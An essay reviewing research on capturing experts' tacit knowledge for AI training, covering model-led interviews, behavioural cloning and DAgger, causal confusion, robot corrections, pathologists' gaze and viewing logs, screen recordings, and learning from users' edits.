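Good interviewers are expensive, but a language model can ask follow-up questions of thousands of people at once. Belinda Li and colleagues tested an early version of this approach, called generative active task elicitation, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 questioned people for a few minutes about the articles they liked to read, when stealing might be acceptable, or what a valid email address looks like. Depending on the version, it invented examples for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. It then used the transcript to predict their answers on new cases.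 Its predictions were generally at least as good as those based on preferences people had written out themselves or examples they had labelled, and often better.

Predicting judgments on new cases is a demanding test, because a fluent transcript that omits the important cue will fail it. But the experiment covered only participants' own preferences on everyday matters, not professional skills or judgments that take years to learn.

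*Data Therapist* (Shin, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that questions an expert about a table of data she uploads, so that outsiders can understand the data. A model reads the table and writes 30 questions. The expert sees ten questions at a time, half from the model and half from a standard list about where datasets come from and how people maintain them. She can answer them, delete them, or attach her own notes to any cell, row or column. Each note prompts five more questions, and the tool ranks the waiting questions by how novel, recent and important they are. It stores the notes and answers in a structured file.

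The tool also checks whether each answer addresses the question and whether it contradicts earlier notes. In one example, the question was how the International Monetary Fund had affected Argentina's position in the dataset. The expert replied that the Fund generally forces the government into mass layoffs, and the tool rejected the answer as incomplete. The check seems to have made the answer more polished, but the accepted revision, which mentions spending cuts and loan conditions, still omits whether Argentina's position rose or fell.

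To test the tool, Shin and colleagues recruited pairs of specialists in molecular biology, accounting, political science and computer security. One member of each pair worked with Data Therapist for 45 minutes, and the other with a human interviewer who stepped in when the specialist got stuck. At least a day later, both rated how informative all the notes were, from 1 to 5.

| Source of the note | Average rating |
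|---|---|
| Expert working with a human interviewer, unprompted | 3.47 |
| The same experts, prompted by the interviewer | 3.74 |
| Expert working with Data Therapist, unprompted | 3.61 |
| The same experts, answering the model's questions | 3.11 |
| The same experts, answering the standard questions | 2.22 |

Experts wrote more informative notes when prompted by the human interviewer than they did unprompted, and less informative notes when questioned by the model. Both differences held in all four fields, though in political science the notes prompted by the model scored only 0.02 points lower than the unprompted ones. With four people on each side, these results are only suggestive. The scale is also odd, because it scored notes by how few people knew what they contained, not by how well they helped a reader understand the data. The researchers still offer a plausible explanation, which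 is that the human interviewer kept asking about variables that remained unclear, while the model's questions tended to be broad ones about what the data might reveal. Shin and colleagues recommend the tool for a first round of questions, before a human interviewer takes over.

Others have used language models to conduct much larger sets of interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from Anthropic Interviewer, in which its model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. Most participants said they were satisfied with the conversation. This is encouraging for recruitment, but satisfaction does not measure how much a model can learn about a skill the interviewee finds hard to describe.

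### What it costs the experts

All of these methods take time from experts, who have little to spare. One data scientist Park and colleagues interviewed could hardly get an hour a week with an expert. Klein and MacGregor warned that the most senior people may be too busy for long interviews, and that less talkative people may avoid them even when they are the best at the job. If a project relies on volunteers, they may therefore be mostly experts who find it easy to explain themselves.

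*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) follows these difficulties through one project. For 12 weeks in the summer of 2025, Szymanski worked alongside three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre. The developers wanted to record real consultations but dropped the idea because it might have damaged lecturers' trust in the service. They recorded a few staged consultations instead, but the recordings needed too much editing to be useful.

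They then built a simulator, in which a language model played a lecturer with a teaching problem and the expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 conversations. The developers had another language model grade the simulated lecturer's questions. It rated them good to excellent, but the experts found them repetitive. One could manage only two or three conversations in one sitting and looked for unusual problems to stay interested. Experts also said that short typed replies did not convey their deeper reasoning, and one thought speaking would have held their attention longer.

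The developers decided that 130 conversations were too few to train on, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They did not evaluate these directly before using them. The experts' advice could have lost whatever made it better than a textbook's, either during the tiring exercise that produced the original conversations or when the developers imitated them.

Experts also struggled to help the developers write criteria that a language model would use to grade the chatbot. In three 90-minute workshops, they kept judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One said it took a while to work out what they were evaluating. The experts could see where the automatic grades differed from their own, but could not change a criterion and see how the grade changed, so most of their edits were small. When the developers later asked experts to grade whole conversations and justify each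 score, the work was so tedious that the developers took it over.

Some experts worried about what they were giving away. One consultant remarked on giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though, the consultant said, it was trying to take their job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers come to them with confidential problems. They took part partly because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project.

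This was one team at one institution, and Szymanski was a member of it. Experts hired through a broker for an unnamed developer have less reason for that kind of trust. An expert who worries about being replaced can easily hold back a useful trick, and an interviewer will struggle to tell this from knowledge the expert cannot put into words.

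## Learning from demonstrations

An expert who cannot describe a skill can usually still perform it while a computer records what she does. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) called real-time control skills "ordinarily tacit". It reported, however, that learning programs given enough recordings of a trained expert had produced rules that behaved much like the expert.

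### Predicting the expert's next action

The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a system to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. The system's policy, π, assigns a probability to every action it could take in a situation x. Training adjusts π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | x) over every step of every demonstration, where a is the expert's action in x. If the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the sum. A probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the worst predictions most strongly.

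This formula does not include the expert's reasons. If a cue is part of x and helps predict a, training can use it, whether or not the expert knows she relies on it. A demonstration also includes the automatic steps that surgeons and programmers leave out when they explain their work.

*Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied the idea to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn twice, line up with the runway and land. The simulator logged about 90,000 control movements, along with the plane's speed, position and angle. A learning program turned each person's log into decision trees, one for each of four controls in each stage of the plan, and the trees then flew the plane.

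*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) includes simplified versions of two decision trees that a program learned from pilots' demonstrations of a sharp left turn. One tree rolls the plane to the left until it reaches a certain tilt, and the other pulls back the stick, pulling harder as the tilt increases. Neither tree refers to the other, but together they produce a coordinated turn, although nobody had told the program to coordinate the two controls. The clones also flew very smoothly, because the program pruned away branches that fitted only the pilots' occasional slips.

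The researchers still had to divide the flight into stages, write the code that switched between them and estimate how long a pilot takes to react themselves. The log recorded when a pilot moved the stick but not what prompted the movement, and Bain and Sammut concede that there is no way to know.

### How small errors add up

Bain and Sammut also found that a clone could fail completely in situations outside the range of its training data. Skilled pilots rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. A clone that drifts slightly off course reaches a situation the pilot never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

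*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound, proved earlier by Ross and Bagnell, on how much worse a clone can perform than the expert it imitates. If a run has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and the clone's average error rate is ε in situations from the expert's own runs, then the clone's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the difference can be as large as 10.

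The bound is so much larger than 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 because it allows for the worst case. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and no chance of one later. If the clone never recovers from that mistake, it gets all 100 steps wrong, so the average number of wrong steps is 10. If mistakes are still irreversible but the risk is the same at every step, the average is about 5.

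Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller on a human player's laps in a racing game whose track floats in space, but adding more laps did not reduce the number of times the car fell off. The laps were very similar and did not teach the controller to recover from its own mistakes. In a Super Mario game, where the expert was a planning program, the trained controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the controller had no example of what to do when standing right next to one.

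Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the missing examples. The developer trains a first policy on the expert's runs, then lets that policy act while the expert says what she would do in each situation it reaches. The developer adds her answers to the data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

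For DAgger, the extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in situations the learner gets into. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If u is 1 and the error rate is again 0.001 over 100 steps, the main term is 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison somewhat favors DAgger because it ignores the constant and assumes that the policy can be just as accurate over a wider range of situations. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

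Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap can also disappear for a different reason. The calculation above takes the error rate as given, whereas they asked how well a clone performs after training on n demonstrations. They considered the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Up to the first departure, the clone and the expert are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. A departure reduces the total reward by at most R, the largest total reward available in a run. With probability 1 − δ, the clone's expected loss compared with the expert is at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The number of steps, T, matters only if longer runs offer more total reward, and then the loss grows with T rather than T².

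This result holds only if training uses the logarithmic penalty described above, the same parameters govern every step, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the expert's policy is among those that training can choose from. Under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods cannot do better in general. Language models meet the first two conditions, but people do not always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues showed that when the expert's actions vary in this way, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T², even if the expert is available to answer questions.

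Robots face a further difficulty because they can turn a joint by any amount, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed list of words. A robot will therefore almost never match the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is perfectly consistent and small disturbances would die out by themselves. In the proof, the recordings do not show which of two physical systems the learner is controlling, and imitating the expert in one destabilises the other.

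The proof covers only fairly simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues found in simulations that errors built up less when a policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. This practice, called action chunking, was already common in robotics. They also proved that ordinary behavioural cloning works if the expert's runs are varied enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. A demonstrator asked for her cleanest performance every time may therefore produce less useful data than one who sometimes starts from an awkward position.

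### Missing and misleading cues

A system that lacks one of the expert's cues may put too much weight on the others, as the model of the doctor's worry did with age. Foster and colleagues' main guarantee does not cover this case. A system can make the same mistake even when it has the right cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that giving a system more information could make it perform worse.

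The standard example of a system learning the wrong cue from demonstrations is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, the driver brakes ten times for 50 frames each, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 99.8% accurate. But a system that drives by this rule never brakes, because the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this system with a better model that brakes in response to pedestrians. Covering up the light would have forced the first system to do the same.

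The pedestrian causes the driver to brake, and braking turns on the light. A system trained only to predict cannot tell cause from effect here, because both the pedestrian and the light are correlated with braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to a link between the expert's present action and what came just before it.

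Hospital records could mislead a system in the same way. A doctor who suspects an infection from how a patient looks may order a blood test and then prescribe an antibiotic. A system trained on these records can learn to prescribe the antibiotic whenever someone has ordered the test. It would predict the doctor's prescriptions well but be useless for deciding which patients need the test.

More recordings of the same driver would not help much, because the light would also be on whenever the driver braked in those. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs, then found the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking the expert about selected situations. Asking the expert once what to do when a pedestrian is in the road and the light is off is enough to rule out the light as the reason for braking.

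### Differences between demonstrators

Sammut and colleagues trained a separate clone for each pilot because the pilots flew the same flight plan differently. A pilot can hold a steady height by adjusting the throttle or by constantly making small changes with the elevators. Mixing styles can be worse than using either one alone. For example, if half the operators steer a robot arm to the left of a cup and half to the right, a system trained to predict the average movement will hit the cup.

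Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, studied the effect of demonstrators' skill. They compared six learning methods on five simulated and three real tasks. For most of the simulated tasks, they had 200 demonstrations from one proficient operator and 300 from six operators, whom they graded as worse, adequate or better. On the harder tasks, systems generally succeeded more often when trained on the proficient operator's smaller set. Training on the mixed set reduced success less for a version of behavioural cloning that used recent observations as well as the current one. The comparison cannot separate the effect of skill from the effect of having several operators, because the mixed set's operators were less skilled on average and each had their own habits.

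Keeping only the best demonstrations would discard examples of mistakes and recoveries. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, keep the poor ones and label them. Their robot model trains on demonstrations of uneven quality, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models, each labelled with how long the attempt took. People also score the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain a mistake. When the robot is working, its operators ask for a fast attempt with the top score and no mistakes.

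The labels still depend on someone recognising good work. Ai and colleagues add that words may not be enough to specify good work, such as how a neatly folded T-shirt looks. They therefore give the robot pictures of the result it should reach next, so nobody has to define neatness.

### Touch and force

A person pressing down coffee grounds feels how hard she is pushing. The robot data that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π*0.6* include only images from three cameras and the positions of the joints and grippers, with no measure of force. Remote operators may not feel the force either. If so, even a skilled barista has to work by sight, and her feel for the right pressure is lost before recording begins.

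Yet one of these robots learned to grind and press coffee, lock the holder into a commercial machine and serve a double espresso, with a success rate of around 90% or more. Pictures can carry some information about force, because coffee grounds sink and cloth stretches under it. A joint that stops short of its target position also shows that something is resisting it. This single example doesn't show how well the approach would work on tasks where the important difference is invisible, such as feeling for a lump under the skin.

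*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that first explores the task and records the order in which contacts normally change. If a contact changes unexpectedly, the robot treats this as a failure and a person helps it recover. The system stores the correction as a return to a normal state of contact rather than as a path through space, so it can reuse the correction when the object is somewhere else.

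### Recovering the aim behind the behaviour

Bain and Sammut blame their clones' brittleness on the lack of any representation of goals. A clone that has learned "pull back the stick at this speed" has no basis for choosing another action if the stick fails. They suggest learning the goals separately from the actions that achieve them. In one method they describe, which Stirling developed in 1995, the expert rates how strongly each control affects each goal, from 0 to 1. A program then works out plans for many situations, including ones where a control has failed.

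Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an expert's goal from behaviour alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the actions that earn the most of a given reward, while the inverse method searches for a reward that would make the expert's actions the best choice. If it finds the right reward, the system can plan its own way to the goal in situations the expert never faced, and may even do better than the expert did.

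Many rewards fit the same behaviour, however. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem formally in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits every expert. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A bigger problem is that different aims may have led to the same actions so far. A doctor who orders a scan for every severe headache may want to catch rare bleeds, or she may want to avoid being sued. Her records fit both aims equally well, and the two would only lead to different actions in a case where the risk of a lawsuit was low but the risk of a bleed was not.

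To choose among the candidate reward functions, researchers have to assume something about how people act, commonly that an expert chooses a course of action with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its total reward. Small departures from the best course then count as noise. But if the expert makes the same mistake consistently, the method will infer that she wanted the result. Errors can also still build up with inverse reinforcement learning. Simchowitz and colleagues' proof applies to it too, unless the system can try out actions or otherwise knows how the world responds to them.

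### What a finished text leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of training InstructGPT, is behavioural cloning applied to text. The situation x is the user's request plus the words of the response so far, and the action a is the next word.

A written answer contains only the words the expert kept, whereas a log of a pilot's control movements contains every movement in order. A lawyer may draft a clause, notice that it conflicts with another one, look up a case and start again. She may write the opening summary last, once she knows what the document says. A system trained on the finished document has to produce the summary first, and its training data includes neither the conflict nor how she noticed it. Records of her edits, screen and gaze could recover some of this missing information.

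The missing checks can also teach a system to make things up. If the lawyer looks up the case and then cites it correctly, the system sees the request and the confident citation but not the search in between. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that training a model on demonstrations containing facts it does not already know teaches it to guess. This is another case of the missing cue, because the lawyer relied on something she had read and the system had not.

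Correcting a chatbot's own answers avoids part of this problem, for the same reason that DAgger does. When Chiao corrects a medical answer, she is fixing a mistake the model actually makes. But the corrected answer is also a finished text, so it shows what she changed without showing how she noticed the mistake.

### What expert corrections add for robots

Amin and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the particular task. The robot then practised, and during some attempts an operator watched and took over when needed. This is a variant of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in. *OHP-RL* (2026) explains that leaving this decision to the expert reduces her burden, because she no longer has to say what she would do at every step.

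To learn from the practice, Amin and colleagues trained a second model to predict how many steps remained until success. They used its predictions to label each action as positive or negative, and then had the robot produce positive ones. The final model completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as the version trained only on demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was at least 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

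These gains come from practice and corrections together. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, and the robot's hourly output doubled. For folding T-shirts and shorts, the company used no corrections, and output rose by 50%. Because the tasks differ, these figures don't show what the corrections added. Practice without corrections also removed one fault, folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and brought success on that test to 97%.

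Amin and colleagues argue that corrections would not have been enough, because taking over disrupts the robot's work, experts' corrections vary in quality, and a correction cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. *WCM* (2026) reports related results for towel folding, cleaning a stovetop and picking up sushi from a rotating surface. The model trained only by imitation completed the fewest tasks per hour, partly because it kept pausing and making tiny movements. Practice made it smoother and more successful. Some of the pauses may have come from the operators, who stop to look or think, and the recording would not capture what they were thinking.

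A few human corrections can help a lot when they guide a robot's practice. Singh, Caniot and Tokekar (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, worked with robots that could do most of a task but failed at the final, precise part. They left the original policy unchanged and trained a small addition to it, using the corrections to decide where the robot should experiment and in which directions. The robot had seven joints, but two or three combinations of joint movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the corrections. The robot searched for better movements within those combinations, so the expert only had to show roughly what kind of adjustment was needed, not the exact movement. Average success on three tasks rose from 33.3% to 75.0%.

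Expert corrections are often imperfect. Amin and colleagues labelled every correction as positive, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections in robot manipulation and found that they were suboptimal and could deviate from what the robot was learning to do. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that corrections to humanoid robots vary in quality, since these robots are hard to control remotely. It also cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator's position and the robot's at the moment of takeover can make the robot jump abruptly. A system that copies every correction would also learn this jump.

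The timing of a correction also affects what the robot learns. An operator who waits for a mistake has to show the robot how to recover from it, and the robot may learn to make the recovery movement even when nothing has gone wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) has operators step in earlier. It pairs what the operator did with what the robot was about to do, and trains the robot to prefer the operator's action. Robots trained this way made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on later corrections. The method relies on operators who can see a mistake coming, a skill they may not be able to explain.

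Robots can now also perform skills that nobody has demonstrated on the same machine. Ai and colleagues' model folded a T-shirt with a robot, although its training data included no laundry tasks on that robot. It did as well as expert operators controlling the same robot, but they were trying to fold with it for the first time.

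## Recording how experts work

A finished answer doesn't show how the expert reached it, and the expert's later account may be incomplete or wrong. A recording made during the work partly avoids both problems. It can capture where a pathologist looked on a slide, what an accountant clicked or which sentence an editor deleted, without any of them having to explain it. The developer then has to work out what the behaviour meant.

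### Eye movements

When people look at a picture, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second and then jump to another. An eye tracker records the position and duration of each rest, or fixation. A digitised tissue slide is far too large to fit on a screen at a useful magnification, so a pathologist pans and zooms, and the same point on the screen shows different tissue at different times. Software therefore combines her gaze with a log of the viewport, the part of the slide on the screen at each moment. Suppose the window is 2,000 pixels wide and shows a strip of the slide 10,000 pixels wide, starting 40,000 pixels from the slide's left edge. A fixation 500 pixels from the window's left edge falls 40,000 + 500 × (10,000/2,000) = 42,500 pixels from the slide's left edge.

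In *PathoGaze1.0*, Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 pathologists at Ohio State University as they searched 397 lymph node slides for breast cancer that had spread. The data cover 18.69 hours, about 172,000 eye fixations and 1,140 diagnoses. The location of any tumour on the slides was already known.

A gaze record shows where a pathologist looked but not what she concluded. Thai and colleagues classify missed tumours by how long the pathologist looked at them. They call a miss a search error if she never fixated on the tumour, a recognition failure if she looked for less than half a second, and a wrong decision if she looked for longer. A long look can therefore come before a correct diagnosis or a wrong one, and the half-second limit is itself a guess about what she was thinking. In the first of two experiments, the researchers also asked participants to type their reasons, but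 the notes were "too brief to be useful", so they used interviews instead in the second.

A system that imitates gaze can also learn to copy failed searches. In the first experiment, the pathologists correctly diagnosed 94.7% of slides with tumours larger than 2 mm, but only 41.2% of those with tumours between 0.2 and 2 mm. A developer who knows the correct diagnoses can remove the failed searches, but this leaves little training data for the hardest slides.

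Developers mostly use these records as weak supervision, meaning labels that are easy to collect but imprecise. *Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* suggests that signals such as changes in magnification could produce maps of where a model should attend. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists’ Viewing Patterns* did this by turning logs from doctors diagnosing skin samples into heatmaps. Using the heatmaps to guide a model's training made the model better at finding the important regions.

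### From a viewing log to a pathology system

*Pathology-CoT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used only the slide viewer's log, without an eye tracker. Eight pathologists at Stanford, from trainees to senior doctors, examined 137 slides from 25 cases of colorectal cancer to see whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Over 10.6 hours, the log recorded an average of 257 viewports per slide, too many to give directly to a model.

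A program reduced each log to a short list of actions. If the pathologist held the view still for more than one second, or panned continuously for more than two, the program recorded an "inspect". It recorded a rapid zoom to full resolution as a "peek". The program then dropped wide overviews, merged boxes that covered nearly the same tissue, and removed large boxes that contained a more specific one. Finally, it rounded each magnification to that of a standard microscope lens, so a view at 12× became an inspection at 10×. These rules also involve guesses, since a pathologist who stops to answer a colleague's question will appear to be inspecting whatever is on the screen.

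The log did not record why the pathologist zoomed in on a region, so Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft explanations of why an expert would look there and what the tissue showed. The model received the task, images of the region and, where available, a transcript of what the pathologist had said while working. Two other pathologists then accepted, edited or rejected each draft. In a timing test, reviewing a draft took them 16 to 19 seconds on average, compared with 85 to 106 seconds to type an explanation from scratch, and they left about four-fifths of the drafts unchanged.

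Wang and colleagues overstate their result when they say it captures experts' thinking. The reviewers could judge whether a reason fitted the tissue, but not whether it was why somebody else had zoomed in. The researchers acknowledge that the drafts may also have influenced the reviewers.

In Pathology-o3, the system they tested, a small image-recognition model learned from 1,521 of the recorded boxes which regions to propose on a new slide. Gemini 2.5 Pro then described each region and combined the descriptions into a diagnosis. The system apparently did not learn from the experts' reasons, so the experiment tests the value of knowing where to look. The table compares Pathology-o3 with OpenAI's o3 without this guidance, on the Stanford slides and on 321 slides from Sweden. Precision is the share of positive diagnoses that were correct, and recall is the share of cancers found.

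| System and slides | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology-o3, Stanford | 84.5% | 100% | 75.4% |
| o3, Stanford | 46.7% | 87.5% | 57.8% |
| Pathology-o3, Sweden | 62.9% | 97.6% | 69.4% |
| o3, Sweden | 15.5% | 82.9% | 40.2% |

These figures cannot all be right if each row describes one set of yes-or-no diagnoses. A system with 100% recall makes only false alarms as errors. With a precision of 84.5%, false alarms can make up at most 15.5% of all slides, so accuracy should be at least 84.5%, not 75.4%. On the Swedish slides, o3's figures imply that about 13% contained cancer, while Pathology-o3's imply about 51%. If o3's figures and Pathology-o3's recall and accuracy are correct, Pathology-o3's precision was about 60% at Stanford and 29% in Sweden. It would still beat o3, but by much less than the table suggests.

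Wang and colleagues also tested the guidance with several other models. On average, the learned boxes raised precision by 11.8% and recall by 17.9%, almost as much as a senior pathologist's viewing record did. But the models without guidance were given only a small image of the whole slide, so part of the gain may come from magnification alone. Magnified regions chosen at random would have been a fairer baseline.

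Showing the regions in reverse or random order hardly changed the results. For this task, the system seems to need the places a pathologist looked but not their order. Wang and colleagues caution that the order may matter more in other tasks, such as grading prostate cancer.

Developers can also generate viewing paths without recording anyone. *CPathAgent* (2025) used AI models to produce 278,000 training items, including step-by-step reasoning along invented paths. This is much cheaper, but the generated paths are unlikely to contain search habits that pathologists have never written down.

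### Screen recordings

A screen log pairs what was on a worker's screen with what she clicked or typed next, so it suits behavioural cloning. Many recordings, however, show only the screen. Bowen Baker and his colleagues at OpenAI addressed this problem in *Video PreTraining* (2022), using the game Minecraft. They paid people to play while software recorded about 2,000 hours of their screens, keys and mouse. They used this data to train a model to infer which key a player had pressed from the video before and after. Inferring a past action is easier than predicting the next one because the later frames show the past action's result. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a second model to play by imitating the labelled actions.

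The developer still has to guess the player's aim, and office work makes this harder. If an accountant opens a spreadsheet, reads an email and changes a figure, the developer can't tell from the log whether the email caused the change. The developer also has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and whether someone who paused for two minutes was thinking or taking a break. A language model can write an instruction that fits the clicks, but the instruction may be as misleading as a plausible reason for zooming in on a slide.

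### Think-aloud recordings and written reasoning

Speech can fill some of these gaps if the recording lines it up with the behaviour. In 2021 Alexandros Karargyris and colleagues published recordings of a radiologist's gaze on 1,083 chest X-rays and the reports dictated at the same time. A developer can match a phrase such as "enlarged heart" with the area the radiologist was looking at. The match is approximate, since people often look at something before they mention it. A dictated report is also meant for another doctor, so it leaves out hesitations that a think-aloud report might include.

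The clearest tests of whether human reasoning helps a model used written solutions rather than speech. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and his colleagues at OpenAI trained a model with 6 billion parameters on several thousand school mathematics problems. The model solved 20.6% of new problems when trained on worked solutions that people had written, but only 5.2% when trained to give just the final answer. This comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from learning human reasoning and how much came from working through a problem in steps before answering.

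Eric Zelikman and his colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could get much of that benefit from its own reasoning. In their method, STaR, a model starts with a few worked examples, writes many explanations and trains on those that lead to the right answer. On a test of common sense, a model trained this way scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained on answers alone.

In a 2024 video about its o1 model, an OpenAI researcher said that a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve its own reasoning could do better than one trained on reasoning that people had written. DeepSeek has similarly argued that human examples can limit a model to human ways of solving a problem. But its R1-Zero model, trained without such examples, mixed languages and produced reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek first trained its successor, R1, on thousands of readable examples, largely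 written by models and tidied by people. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition problems, about 9 points more than R1-Zero, though DeepSeek had also changed other parts of the training.

Developers therefore seem to need little human reasoning beyond a few starting examples when a program can check the answer. This is much weaker evidence about work without such checks, such as legal strategy or a difficult diagnosis. Think-aloud recordings might be more useful there, but neither the mathematics results nor Pathology-o3 tests that.

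### Edits to drafts

People who use a writing assistant often correct its draft before sending it, which produces training data at no extra cost. Developers can use the corrected text as a demonstration, or compare it with the draft as a preference pair in which the correction is the better text. They can also give the model a lower reward the more the user changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines these uses.

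Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to put into words the preference behind a user's edit to a model's draft. Their framework, PRELUDE, measures the user's effort as the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user could insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the corrected version. Above a set threshold, GPT-4 compares the two versions and describes the preference that best explains the change, such as "bullet points". The system stores this description with a numerical summary of the task. When given a similar task, it retrieves the descriptions from the closest past cases, merges them and adds the result to the model's instructions, without retraining the model.

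In tests of 200 rounds each on summaries and emails, this method required less editing in total than the alternatives. But GPT-4 also simulated the user, following hidden preferences that the researchers had written down. For a news article, for example, the preference was for short, playful sentences for young children. The tests show that the method can recover a preference someone has already put into words, which is easier than recovering a tacit one.

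An expert's edit can have several explanations. If a doctor replaces "You may be having a heart attack" with "Call an ambulance now", she may want to avoid alarming the patient, to put instructions first or to save words. Corrections to other answers could help show which reason applies. A sentence she leaves alone is also ambiguous, since she may like it or may be in a hurry.

The draft can influence the user as well. For this reason, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) replaced editing by having the system and the user each write their own version. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the user has to do all the writing the assistant was supposed to save her.

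How much a text gets edited also depends on the editor. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers revising abstracts made smaller changes to AI-written ones than to human-written ones, by about 63 characters on average, but those with doctorates made larger changes to the AI-written ones. A developer who treated light editing as a sign of quality would therefore overrate AI text when the editors were less experienced.

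More detailed feedback can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers used each version and the one before it as a preference pair. Because the two versions differed in only one passage, the model being trained could learn which change made one better than the other. This worked better than training on ordinary comparisons or on complete rewrites. But it relies on people's stated reasons, so it loses one advantage of recording edits.

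Professional writers' edits provide some evidence that this kind of data captures skill. Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues collected over 8,000 edits that professional writers made to AI-written text for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). The text came from three models, and the writers corrected similar faults in all three. The researchers then gave language models a few examples of the edits and asked them to find and rewrite weak passages. Writers ranked text edited by other writers first, text edited by a model second and unedited text last. The models had learned part of the skill from the examples but were still far from matching the professionals. The group's later work, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), uses edits to build a reward for good writing.

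### Consent and working under observation

Experts may work differently when they know someone is recording them. In a 2010 study, Douglas Rex and his colleagues secretly recorded seven experienced doctors performing colonoscopies, then told them about the cameras. Once the doctors knew, they spent about 50% longer inspecting the bowel, and their technique improved. Jocelyn Srigley and her colleagues found in 2014 that staff at a Canadian hospital used hand sanitiser about three times as often when an auditor was in sight.

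In both cases observation improved the work, which may suit a developer who wants careful examples. But people may also do whatever they think the observer values. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Cathy Bussewitz of the Associated Press describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers tracked how long she spent with chronically ill patients. They told her to spend less time, though she often needed interpreters to talk to these patients. If she had complied, a system trained on her appointments could have learned to hurry as though that were part of her expertise.

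To keep behaviour natural, Thai and colleagues asked pathologists to work as they would in the clinic, without a chin rest. This made the eye tracking less precise, and in five recording sessions the error was large enough to make fixation locations less reliable. The participants consented in writing to having their data collected and released, and they could withdraw.

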